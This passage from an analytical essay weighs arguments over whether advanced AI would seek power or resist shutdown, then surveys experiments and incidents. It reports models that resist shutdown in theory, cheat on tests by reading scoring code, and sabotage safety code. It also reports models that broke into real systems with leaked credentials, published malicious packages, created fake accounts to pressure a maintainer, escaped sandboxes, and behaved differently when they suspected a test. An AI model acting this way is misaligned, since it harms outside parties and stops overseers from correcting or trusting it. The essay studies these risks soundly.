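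This is probably the best answer that defenders have to the 90% calculation. Developers can respond by including shutdown requests in training, which would rule out the other three rankings in situations like those used in training. The remaining disagreement is about whether what the model learned would carry over to unfamiliar situations with much higher stakes, and experiments on current models bear on that more directly than any theorem. *The Veto Variable* calls it "an open empirical question" whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

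### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow and Thorstad both point out that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains an inference. Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve most goals, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024), whom Thorstad quotes, define instrumental convergence more cautiously. They claim only that gaining resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals.

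That is easier to defend, but a prediction about what AI systems will do needs the part they left out. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't going to try, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he would probably fail anyway. Defining power as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up doesn't help either. Power in that sense is useful for any goal, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes from that that superintelligent machines will hoard them.

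In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a question even about usefulness, arguing that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, for instance, the account still has to specify a baseline for comparison.

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When there are more options or a series of choices, Sia is biased towards actions with more certain results, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

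The bias towards keeping desires comes from the same kind of arithmetic as the shutdown example. If Sia keeps its desires, it will later pick whichever of two prizes it now thinks better. If it changes them, it will later pick one particular prize. That makes three possible results. If their values to Sia are independent draws from the same distribution, the better of the first two has a two-in-three chance of beating the third. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this bias, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

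Gallow's results are consistent with the 75% in the shutdown example, since refusing leaves Sia with more choices. But he denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can either stop and live or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again after every round it survives. Only one plan declines to play at the start, and all the others begin with a round. Other things being equal, a Sia that settles on a whole plan in advance will probably play. The biases can also conflict, since a plan to seize power may open up many later choices but have unpredictable results. Gallow told readers of a draft that he had no idea which would outweigh the other.

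A bias toward some actions doesn't make any particular one likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that Gallow's results assume total ignorance of the AI's goals. Dropping that assumption could weaken or strengthen the case for AI risk. Developers try to give their systems acceptable goals, which makes power-seeking less likely than it would be with random goals. But companies have reason to train systems for long and ambitious tasks, most of which are easier for a system that stays switched on and has resources.

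Tarsney partly defends convergence in a reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier statement of Thorstad's objections. Using decision trees and agents that maximize expected utility, Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may not predict much. Control of a laboratory would help with some goals and control of a newspaper with others, so we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The prediction becomes firmer as an agent gets close to absolute power, because an option that would let it bring about any outcome it liked is at least as good as the alternatives, however it ranks the outcomes.

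That result is important for defenders because they worry about an AI that could take over completely. It also depends on the agent having that option and not minding what it has to do to take over.

### How much power, and at what cost?

Thorstad thinks the argument must show that AI agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, which is a much stronger claim than that they will pursue power at all. He calls such behavior catastrophic goal pursuit. He says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor.

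He doubts that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports the stronger claim. If an AI were already trying to disempower people, its reasons to avoid shutdown would help explain why they couldn't switch it off. That doesn't show that it would try to disempower them in the first place. The theorem also defines power as the ability to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales has as much reason to seek power as one that wants paperclips.

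Thorstad also objects that the result depends on how we count outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Suppose S becomes five such states in the small example. Five of the eight outcomes are then on the shutdown side, so the chance of refusal falls from 75% to 37.5%. Defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would value the five states much as it values ordinary shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with that reply, but says it gives up the style of argument that produced the original result. Anyone who treats the five states as one outcome also has to show that A, B and C should count as three.

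His last objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he gives to these outcomes would make him a criminal, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. A defender can fairly reply that Thorstad's decency came from evolution and upbringing, and that an AI has had neither. But an AI has had training, often on enormous amounts of human writing. Both the objection and the reply concern premise 3.

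### The bridging premises

The orthogonality thesis and the theorems are reasonably sound if stated modestly. They explain, as evidence about training can't, why a goal unrelated to harming people, such as calculating pi, could still be dangerous. But they make a catastrophe likely only if at least four bridging premises are also true.

The argument depends most heavily on the premise that training will sometimes produce severely misaligned systems. A system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, as Thorstad says, but nobody needs to worry about it. The argument requires systems that care far too little about whether they disempower people, or that could come to value something else so much that it outweighs this concern.

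Stories tend to return at this point. Thorstad quotes one from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumors so that it can run more trials. Without the story, the claim about misspecification remains, but misspecification leads to disaster only if a system takes its instructions literally. Thorstad argues that language models understand people too well to do that. When he put Russell's case to the language model GPT-4o, it refused to infect anyone. The refusal is some evidence about what the model understands, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do.

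The argument also requires that developers fail to find and fix the problem in time. Carlsmith includes this premise when he describes misaligned systems as still looking attractive to deploy. Thorstad grants that bad goals may be hard to detect, because AI systems are difficult to interpret and one that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to hide that goal. But he doubts that this makes extreme cases likely.

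The argument also requires the system to want power enough to accept everything that taking it from humanity would involve. Instrumental convergence gives the system a reason to take power, but other things it cares about may give it stronger reasons not to.

Finally, the system has to be able to succeed, and its success has to be a catastrophe. Tarsney suggests that losing control might be terrible in itself, that the system might use its power for a goal that leaves no room for people, or that it might kill or enslave people along the way so that they could never threaten it. He defends a part of the argument that many philosophers doubt, but he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole, mainly because he thinks it is still unclear whether it will be hard to reliably train out unwanted tendencies.

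## Can an agent with one goal stand for an agent with many?

The paperclip maximizer has only one goal, but today's language models don't seem to be like that. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised this objection in an essay published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but one sentence in the warnings started a dispute about whether it matters that the paperclip maximizer has a single goal.

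In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the pessimists' argument. In their account, developers train an AI on many kinds of task, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the AI learns either to want power or to reason in ways that predictably lead it to seek power. It then treats the real world as one more task and takes power from people. Amodei thinks pessimists mistake this vague conceptual argument for proof. He says one of its hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it as clean consequentialists, choosing actions only by their expected results.

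He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated. Models first learn to predict a huge amount of human writing, and from it they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas". Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, and less to give the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

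### Amodei's argument without a story

Amodei thinks AI could destroy humanity, but he denies that first principles show this to be inevitable, or even probable. He offers an argument that he calls more moderate and more robust. AI models are unpredictable and develop many strange behaviors for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, and more so as models learn to complete longer tasks. Some will be destructive, at first on a small scale and later perhaps for everyone. He writes, "We don’t need a specific narrow story for how it happens."

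He then gives several possible stories. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals, or that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. It might develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. It might seek power because it has the character of someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind, whether or not power is useful to it.

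Removing any one of these examples wouldn't weaken the argument, because its main support is the strange behavior that developers have already seen, including obsessions, deception and blackmail. Removing all the examples would weaken it somewhat. Suppose one strange behavior in ten is persistent and one in ten is dangerous. If the two traits are independent, one behavior in a hundred has both, but if they aren't, the share could be anything from zero to one in ten. The examples help to show that some behaviors could have both traits, but not how many do, and Amodei doesn't claim to know.

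One reader on LessWrong mistook Amodei's examples for his argument, and summarized it as the fear that an AI might watch *Terminator* and do the same. Another pointed out that Amodei had said his argument didn't depend on any particular story. The first reader partly conceded this, but still thought that none of the examples addressed the usual case for AI risk, which is that power is useful whatever an agent wants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained instead that Amodei's conclusion was obvious and far too modest. Mowshowitz wrote that of course such systems could get out of control, and that if they don't, it will be because people acted wisely to prevent it.

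### Do a hundred goals give the same result as one?

Mowshowitz also called the sentence about monomania a straw man, and reproduced a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that quoted its founder, Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says people talked about a superintelligence with one goal because the mechanics are easier to explain that way. He says a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would give exactly the same results. He compares critics of the single goal to conspiracy theorists who hear a simple calculation about burning jet fuel, notice that it leaves out relativity, and accuse its author of denying relativity. In his view, the argument depends only on the idea that the things the AI wants do not include a universe full of sentient beings who enjoy their lives and care about each other.

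Yudkowsky defends the paperclip maximizer as a simplified model, and the test is whether putting the other goals back would change the result. In his example of an agent with three goals, a paperclip scores 2 points, a staple 3 and a giant mechanical clock 1,000. If a staple takes as much metal as a paperclip, the agent never makes paperclips. If a clock also takes more than 334 times as much metal as a staple, the agent makes only staples.

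Most people don't value things this way, because they care less about the hundredth pair of shoes than about the first. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that the terms level off at different rates. Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 units of resources to divide between two projects. If it gives x units to the first and y to the second, its score is x + 100·ln(1 + y). Each extra unit for the first project adds 1 point, while an extra unit for the second adds about 100/(1 + y) points, which starts near 100 and falls to 1 when y reaches 99. The agent therefore gives the second project 99 units and the first 999,901. If there were a hundred projects of the second kind, each would get 99 units, and the first project would still get about 99% of the resources.

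If the same agent had only 99 units, it would spend all of them on the second project, and an observer would see no sign that it cared about the first.

Now suppose the score is 2·log(x) + 3·log(y). The agent stops moving resources when another unit would add the same amount to the score in either project, which means that 2/x = 3/y. It gives 40% to the first project and 60% to the second however much it has, so an agent with many goals doesn't always act like an agent with one.

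People still get nothing, because neither project involves them. If we add a third term, 0.01·log(h), where h is the amount spent on human welfare, their share is 0.01/5.01, or about 0.2%.

| What the agent is trying to maximize | First project | Second project | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 100·log(1 + y) | 999,901 | 99 | 0 |
| 2·log(x) + 3·log(y) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| 2·log(x) + 3·log(y) + 0.01·log(h) | 399,202 | 598,802 | 1,996 |
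| x + 100·log(1 + y) + 0.01·log(h) | about 999,901 | 99 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same term for human welfare. People receive about 2,000 units when the agent's other goals level off, and twice as much if the agent becomes twice as rich. If that term is instead paired with a goal that never levels off, they receive a hundredth of a unit, however rich the agent becomes. So the number of goals matters less than their shape and whether any of them depends on people.

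A share of 0.2% could be plenty. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky says that about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light falls on Earth. An agent that controlled the solar system and set aside 0.2% of it for people could give them more than four million times that much. He argues that a superintelligence would refuse to leave Earth even its own sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault would not send you that just because he can easily afford to. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would spare us just because we need so little. It applies to the agent in the second row, which doesn't care about people at all, but not to the one in the third.

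An agent that cares slightly about people may still get rid of them if they are also a threat. In the third row, leaving people nothing would be infinitely bad, because log(h) falls without limit as h approaches zero. If we replace log(h) with log(1 + h), the agent still sets aside about 2,000 units for people, but getting rid of them now lowers its score by only a small, finite amount. It would score higher without them if tolerating them meant losing more than about 1.3% of its resources, for instance because they kept trying to switch it off.

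The agent might also care about something that only resembles human welfare. Carlsmith describes the worry that a slightly wrong measure of what people value works well enough in familiar situations but will diverge from their actual values when a very powerful agent pushes it to an extreme. An AI that valued smiles might serve people well until it could produce smiles without happiness. Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive, and points out that it would also imply that most people are paperclip maximizers relative to each other, because their values differ slightly too.

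Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on how likely training is to produce the right kind of concern for people. He thinks a hundred goals are practically no more likely than one to include it, just as a hundred monkeys at typewriters are practically no more likely than one to produce Shakespeare. That is correct if the chance for each goal is tiny. If each of a hundred independent goals has a one in a billion chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about one in ten million. But if each has a one in a hundred chance, that rises to 63%.

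Yudkowsky expects the reply that learning from human writing should make models much more likely to have human values. He answers that monkeys who typed letters in the combinations common in English would also be much more likely to produce Shakespeare, but they still wouldn't produce it. Amodei's account of personas suggests a different comparison, in which a model that imitates a whole human character gets some concern for other people as part of it. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* similarly argues that today's systems behave quite like people because developers trained them to model human text. The monkey analogy can't settle which comparison is better, because the two sides disagree about the chance of success.

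### Goals that an agent can finish

Amodei's critics assume that at least one of the AI's goals would always be better served by more resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an agent need not want to control everything if its goals are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give an AI values for which extra resources eventually matter little, if that is what keeps human values from becoming dangerous.

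The usual objection is Bostrom's example of a machine that never stops counting its million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, makes the same point about an agent that wants only ten. In AI Frontiers' version, the AI eventually converts the whole solar system into counting equipment. But each check raises the agent's expected score by less than the one before. If the agent starts with a doubt of one in a million and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first check adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ and the fourth adds only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

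A second goal can change the result here. If each check lowered the agent's score on another goal by just a billionth of a point, it would stop after the third. But the second goal only has this effect if checking interferes with it. An agent that also wanted exactly one million staples would keep checking, and would count the staples too.

A deadline may be a better remedy. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible, and says that hoarding resources would only waste its time. That seems right for the trip itself. Afterwards, though, the agent could still check whether the milk had arrived, and bring more if it hadn't. If its goal is instead to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing it does after that can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep checking. It might still do something drastic during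 the ten minutes.

Repeating goals are harder to judge. An agent that has to make a million paperclips every year has a reason not to take over the planet to recount this year's, since people might fight back and ruin next year's production. That is more likely than a miscount after thousands of recounts. But this protects people only while they are strong enough to fight back, and an agent with a target for every future year also has a reason to make sure nobody ever switches it off.

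Some practical proposals depend on AI systems having wants that are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* mainly considers an AI that largely wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but is so keen to score well that its safety work is sloppy. If the developers satisfied that desire, the AI might concentrate on the work. They would first need to know that it could be content with what they gave it and wouldn't keep trying to make its score more certain.

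### Agents that follow rules

An agent can also have limits on how it pursues its goals, such as a rule against lying, but that rule can take several forms. If the rule is a penalty of 10 points for each lie, the agent will tell any lie that gains it more than 10 points. If the rule removes lies from the agent's options, it won't lie however much it would gain. If the agent instead wants there to be as few lies as possible in the world, it might tell one lie to prevent two, and it has a reason to control everyone else who might lie.

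Mowshowitz thinks that rules won't help much. He argues that an agent guided by virtue would conclude that it is good to become more powerful, and that an agent that followed rules would too, as far as its rules allowed. This is plausible for ordinary kinds of power, such as money and skill. The argument is weaker for taking over the world, because an agent could have a rule against taking control away from people.

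It is harder to give an AI the right kind of rule. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that systems that learn by maximizing a reward tend to turn rules into goals about outcomes. For example, when trainers try to teach them that lying is bad, they learn that getting caught lying is bad. If so, a system could appear to follow a rule for as long as its trainers were able to catch it breaking the rule.

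### Does great ability require consequentialism?

Amodei's sentence about monomania made two claims: that the usual argument assumes a single goal, and that it assumes a consequentialist. Yudkowsky's reply deals with the first. A LessWrong reader who defended Amodei against the charge of attacking a straw man connected the two, arguing that a consequentialist superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples would still look monomaniacal, because it would fill the universe with whichever molecule counted as either and took the fewest resources to make. The reader thought Amodei's real mistake was calling this a hidden assumption when other people had argued for it at length.

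Byrnes gives one of the clearest arguments for expecting consequentialists. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. It must have some way of finding actions that succeed, and Byrnes sees only two that work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that will bring about the future it wants, or it has learned to imitate people who already know what to do. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and agrees with the optimists that these models aren't ruthless by default, since the people they imitate aren't.

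But Byrnes doesn't think imitation can produce superintelligence. Suppose we sealed millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry with no outside help. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that the choice would have to depend on what the ideas achieved. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human writing would fade. So developers will either turn language models into consequentialists or find another kind of AI that already is one.

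Commenters found two weak points. One noted that developers are making reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, a growing part of language model training. Byrnes thinks it adds little to the models' abilities, but if it adds a lot, they may already be moving away from imitation. The same commenter pointed out that people would make progress in the box without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. A close enough imitation of people might keep something like those instincts as it learned. Byrnes agrees that evolution made people kinder than plain consequentialists, but says nobody yet knows how to do the same for an AI.

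In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen reaches a conclusion similar to Byrnes's. Gillen argues that a system that can overcome unexpected obstacles must have some model of why actions lead to particular results, and must choose its actions because they lead to those results. Gillen once thought that people could use language models safely because the models didn't seem to work this way, but now thinks this view overlooked what a system needs to be superhumanly useful.

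This is a good argument that very capable systems will plan, but it doesn't show that they will be consequentialists, which here means choosing actions only by their results. Someone cooking dinner for friends picks ingredients that will make a good meal and changes the menu if the shop has run out of fish, but doesn't consider stealing from the neighbors. Another of Amodei's defenders on LessWrong made the same point about programming. An AI might recognize that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing some software, and still spend all its time thinking about code because its training shaped it to think that way.

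The defender was replying to a reader who argued that even if one company builds a powerful AI that doesn't seek power, someone else can build a stronger one that does. The defender called this a different argument, about what reckless people will do. It is still a serious argument, but it needs evidence about competition between developers and about how much ability an AI loses by having scruples. A third commenter believes competition does favor agents that seek power, but admits that nobody has proved the strong version of this claim and thinks it's reasonable of Amodei to want a proof. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that Amodei has the burden of proof backwards and that a company should have to show its project won't destroy the world.

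Amodei and Byrnes largely agree about how current models behave, so their good behavior can't settle the disagreement. Changes in behavior as models take on longer tasks and learn more from rewards would be more informative. If Byrnes is right, the models that go furthest beyond human knowledge should become less and less selective about how they get results. If Amodei is right that training can also shape a model's methods, some of those models should still reject ruthless plans that would work better.

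## What do experiments on real systems say about the premises?

Experiments on today's AI systems can test one of the five premises fairly directly, namely that training does not reliably give a system the final goal its developers intended. They can also show whether models gather resources as a means to other ends, though that is far from seeking power over humanity. The orthogonality thesis needs no experiment because it is about which minds are possible. Nobody can yet test whether a much more capable system would overcome human resistance. Researchers have also tried to check the paperclip story's assumption that a capable machine that goes wrong will keep going wrong in the same direction.

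### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the fear of a paperclip maximizer assumes a "supercoherent" machine. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, but they undermine their own plans and change their minds about what they want. An AI might also fail without pursuing any consistent goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who include Sohl-Dickstein, found a way to measure this. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average:

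Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its error is all random variation. Suppose a model answers a four-option question 30 times, and the correct answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error as the squared distance from the correct answer.

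| Answers in 30 tries | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 A, 15 B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 15 A, 5 B, 5 C, 5 D | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 27 A, 1 B, 1 C, 1 D | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.93 |

The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence even though it is right nine times out of ten, because the ratio depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes, not on how many. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different measure of error, based on the logarithms of probabilities, but squared distance gave similar results.

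The experiments used at least 30 samples per question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In all these settings, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

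Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were much less consistent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate. This rules out the simplest version of that explanation, but a long chain of reasoning may also make more of the options look defensible, whichever model produces it.

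The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, erred more consistently. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned where the lowest point was before they learned to move towards it steadily.

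Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Do mistakes on benchmarks reveal goals?

In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the ratio is weak evidence of whether a system is dangerous. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, but it might still pursue goals contrary to ours. RobertM adds that a small model that gets a task consistently wrong lacks the ability to do it, which is different from having another goal. He also accuses the researchers of selective emphasis, since the larger models' errors were no less consistent in most of their experiments on model size.

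Sohl-Dickstein replied that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. Developers work hard to reduce their models' total error but don't try to change how it divides into bias and variance, so the pattern could persist. Sohl-Dickstein would also much rather face a model whose errors were nearly all variance, because it wouldn't pursue the same wrong goal from one run to the next. Another of the researchers conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a better name than coherence, and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. They have since revised their summary of the study.

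A commenter on RobertM's post gave the best defense of the study. If an AI becomes very good at achieving things before it acquires the right goal, it should fail consistently, because a skilled agent with a wrong goal pursues that goal every time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against AI developing this way, though the commenter thought a fair summary would call the evidence "extremely weak".

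That seems about right. The tasks had correct answers, and the researchers think that training had not rewarded the wrong thing in these cases. A wrong answer in a chemistry test is very weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a chance to gain something. A model hiding a goal would have no reason to answer the chemistry questions differently. The answers about disconnection are more relevant, but they show what a model writes when asked, which may not match what it does.

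The study also measured consistency between separate attempts. A model could choose a different bad plan in each attempt and still stick to each one for hours.

### Reward hacking

When training rewards the wrong behavior, the formula doesn't predict scattered errors, because a model that learns that behavior perfectly will make the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues say their results make this problem relatively more important. Its best-documented form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

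*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on difficult programming and research tasks. On one set of research tasks, where o3 could read the code that scored its work, it cheated in about 30% of 128 runs. In a broader set of more than 1,000 runs, where it usually couldn't see the scoring code, it cheated in under 1%. When METR asked o3 whether this behavior was what the user wanted, it generally said no, so the cheating didn't come from misunderstanding the request.

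In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of runs. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior fell by at least 75%.

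This is fairly good evidence for the premise about training, since nobody rewarded the model for sabotage. But the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12% doesn't estimate what ordinary training produces. Rates in ordinary use are far lower. Anthropic says that the misbehavior its monitoring found in Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and was aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. That could still mean thousands of cases in every hundred million completions.

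### Four break-ins

Some of the most serious misbehavior on record happened by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find hidden text in a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. The four cases involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

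Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used one company's leaked credentials to get into that company's database. It had looked for accounts, a phone number and money because it needed them to publish the package, and it published the package to find the text. This is a small-scale example of the instrumental reasoning Bostrom described, by a system that placed no obvious value on money for its own sake.

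The model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this and said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgment in September, after experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it uses the term "recklessness" for the willingness to cause harm for the sake of a task.

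Other experiments replayed the transcript with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say it was real, but hardly changed what it did. Telling the model plainly that it was dealing with a live system stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. A reminder to leave other systems alone made it stop 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier, compared with 0% without a reminder.

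Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. An internal research model stopped when it identified its surroundings as real, although replays suggest this was partly luck.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in an incident of its own in July 2026. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models.

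These results weaken Thorstad's argument that language models understand people too well to follow instructions in disastrous ways. Mythos 5 could often tell what was real and what would do harm, but this understanding had too little effect on its actions. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination with other agents. The incidents resemble the paperclip story in the system's indifference, but not in its ambition. They support the claim that training can fail to instill the limits developers want, but give much less support to the claim that training produces systems with goals of their own.

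They also show that measured incoherence depends heavily on what we count as an error. In Anthropic's later simulation of one such exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. If we score each run as 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of harmful runs, then bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p), and error-incoherence is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is then 0.2 for Mythos 5, whose harmful behavior was mostly consistent, and 0.7 for the newer models. On this scoring, a model that misbehaves less often counts as more incoherent.

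### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

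Mythos 5.2 is also the more capable model. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above even Fable 5.1, an intermediate release, on tasks with checkable answers. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5.

These results contradict the view that each more capable model will overstep its bounds more often, but few careful defenders of the case for AI risk hold that view. Omohundro claimed that certain tendencies will be present unless someone counteracts them, and Anthropic was trying to counteract this one. Added alignment training may explain part of the improvement, since Anthropic found that it reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Capability and training both changed between the two models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability. A better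 test would be to give models of several sizes the same training and see whether the larger ones left the sandbox more often.

Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. The tools indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognize tests.

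Suppose Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 43% of scenarios. To get 3.1% overall, it would have to leave in about 5.4% of the others, which is still far below 39%. For test awareness to explain the whole difference, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios. That can't be ruled out, because the 43% comes from a different set of tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

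Suspicion can also make models behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model may be careless because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or careful because it thinks it is being graded. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2. Until somebody measures the effect, the drop is good evidence that developers can change how models behave in tests like these, but weaker evidence about how the models behave elsewhere.

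### Reading the same results differently

None of these tests gave a model a realistic chance to take control from people. Suppose an agent scores 1 for doing as it is told, 10 for seizing control and 0 for a failed attempt. It will try only if its chance of success is above 10%. If the chance is 1%, it behaves exactly like an agent that would never try. So good behavior by today's models doesn't rule out very different behavior by a more capable successor with the same goals. The *Risk Report* also lists the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

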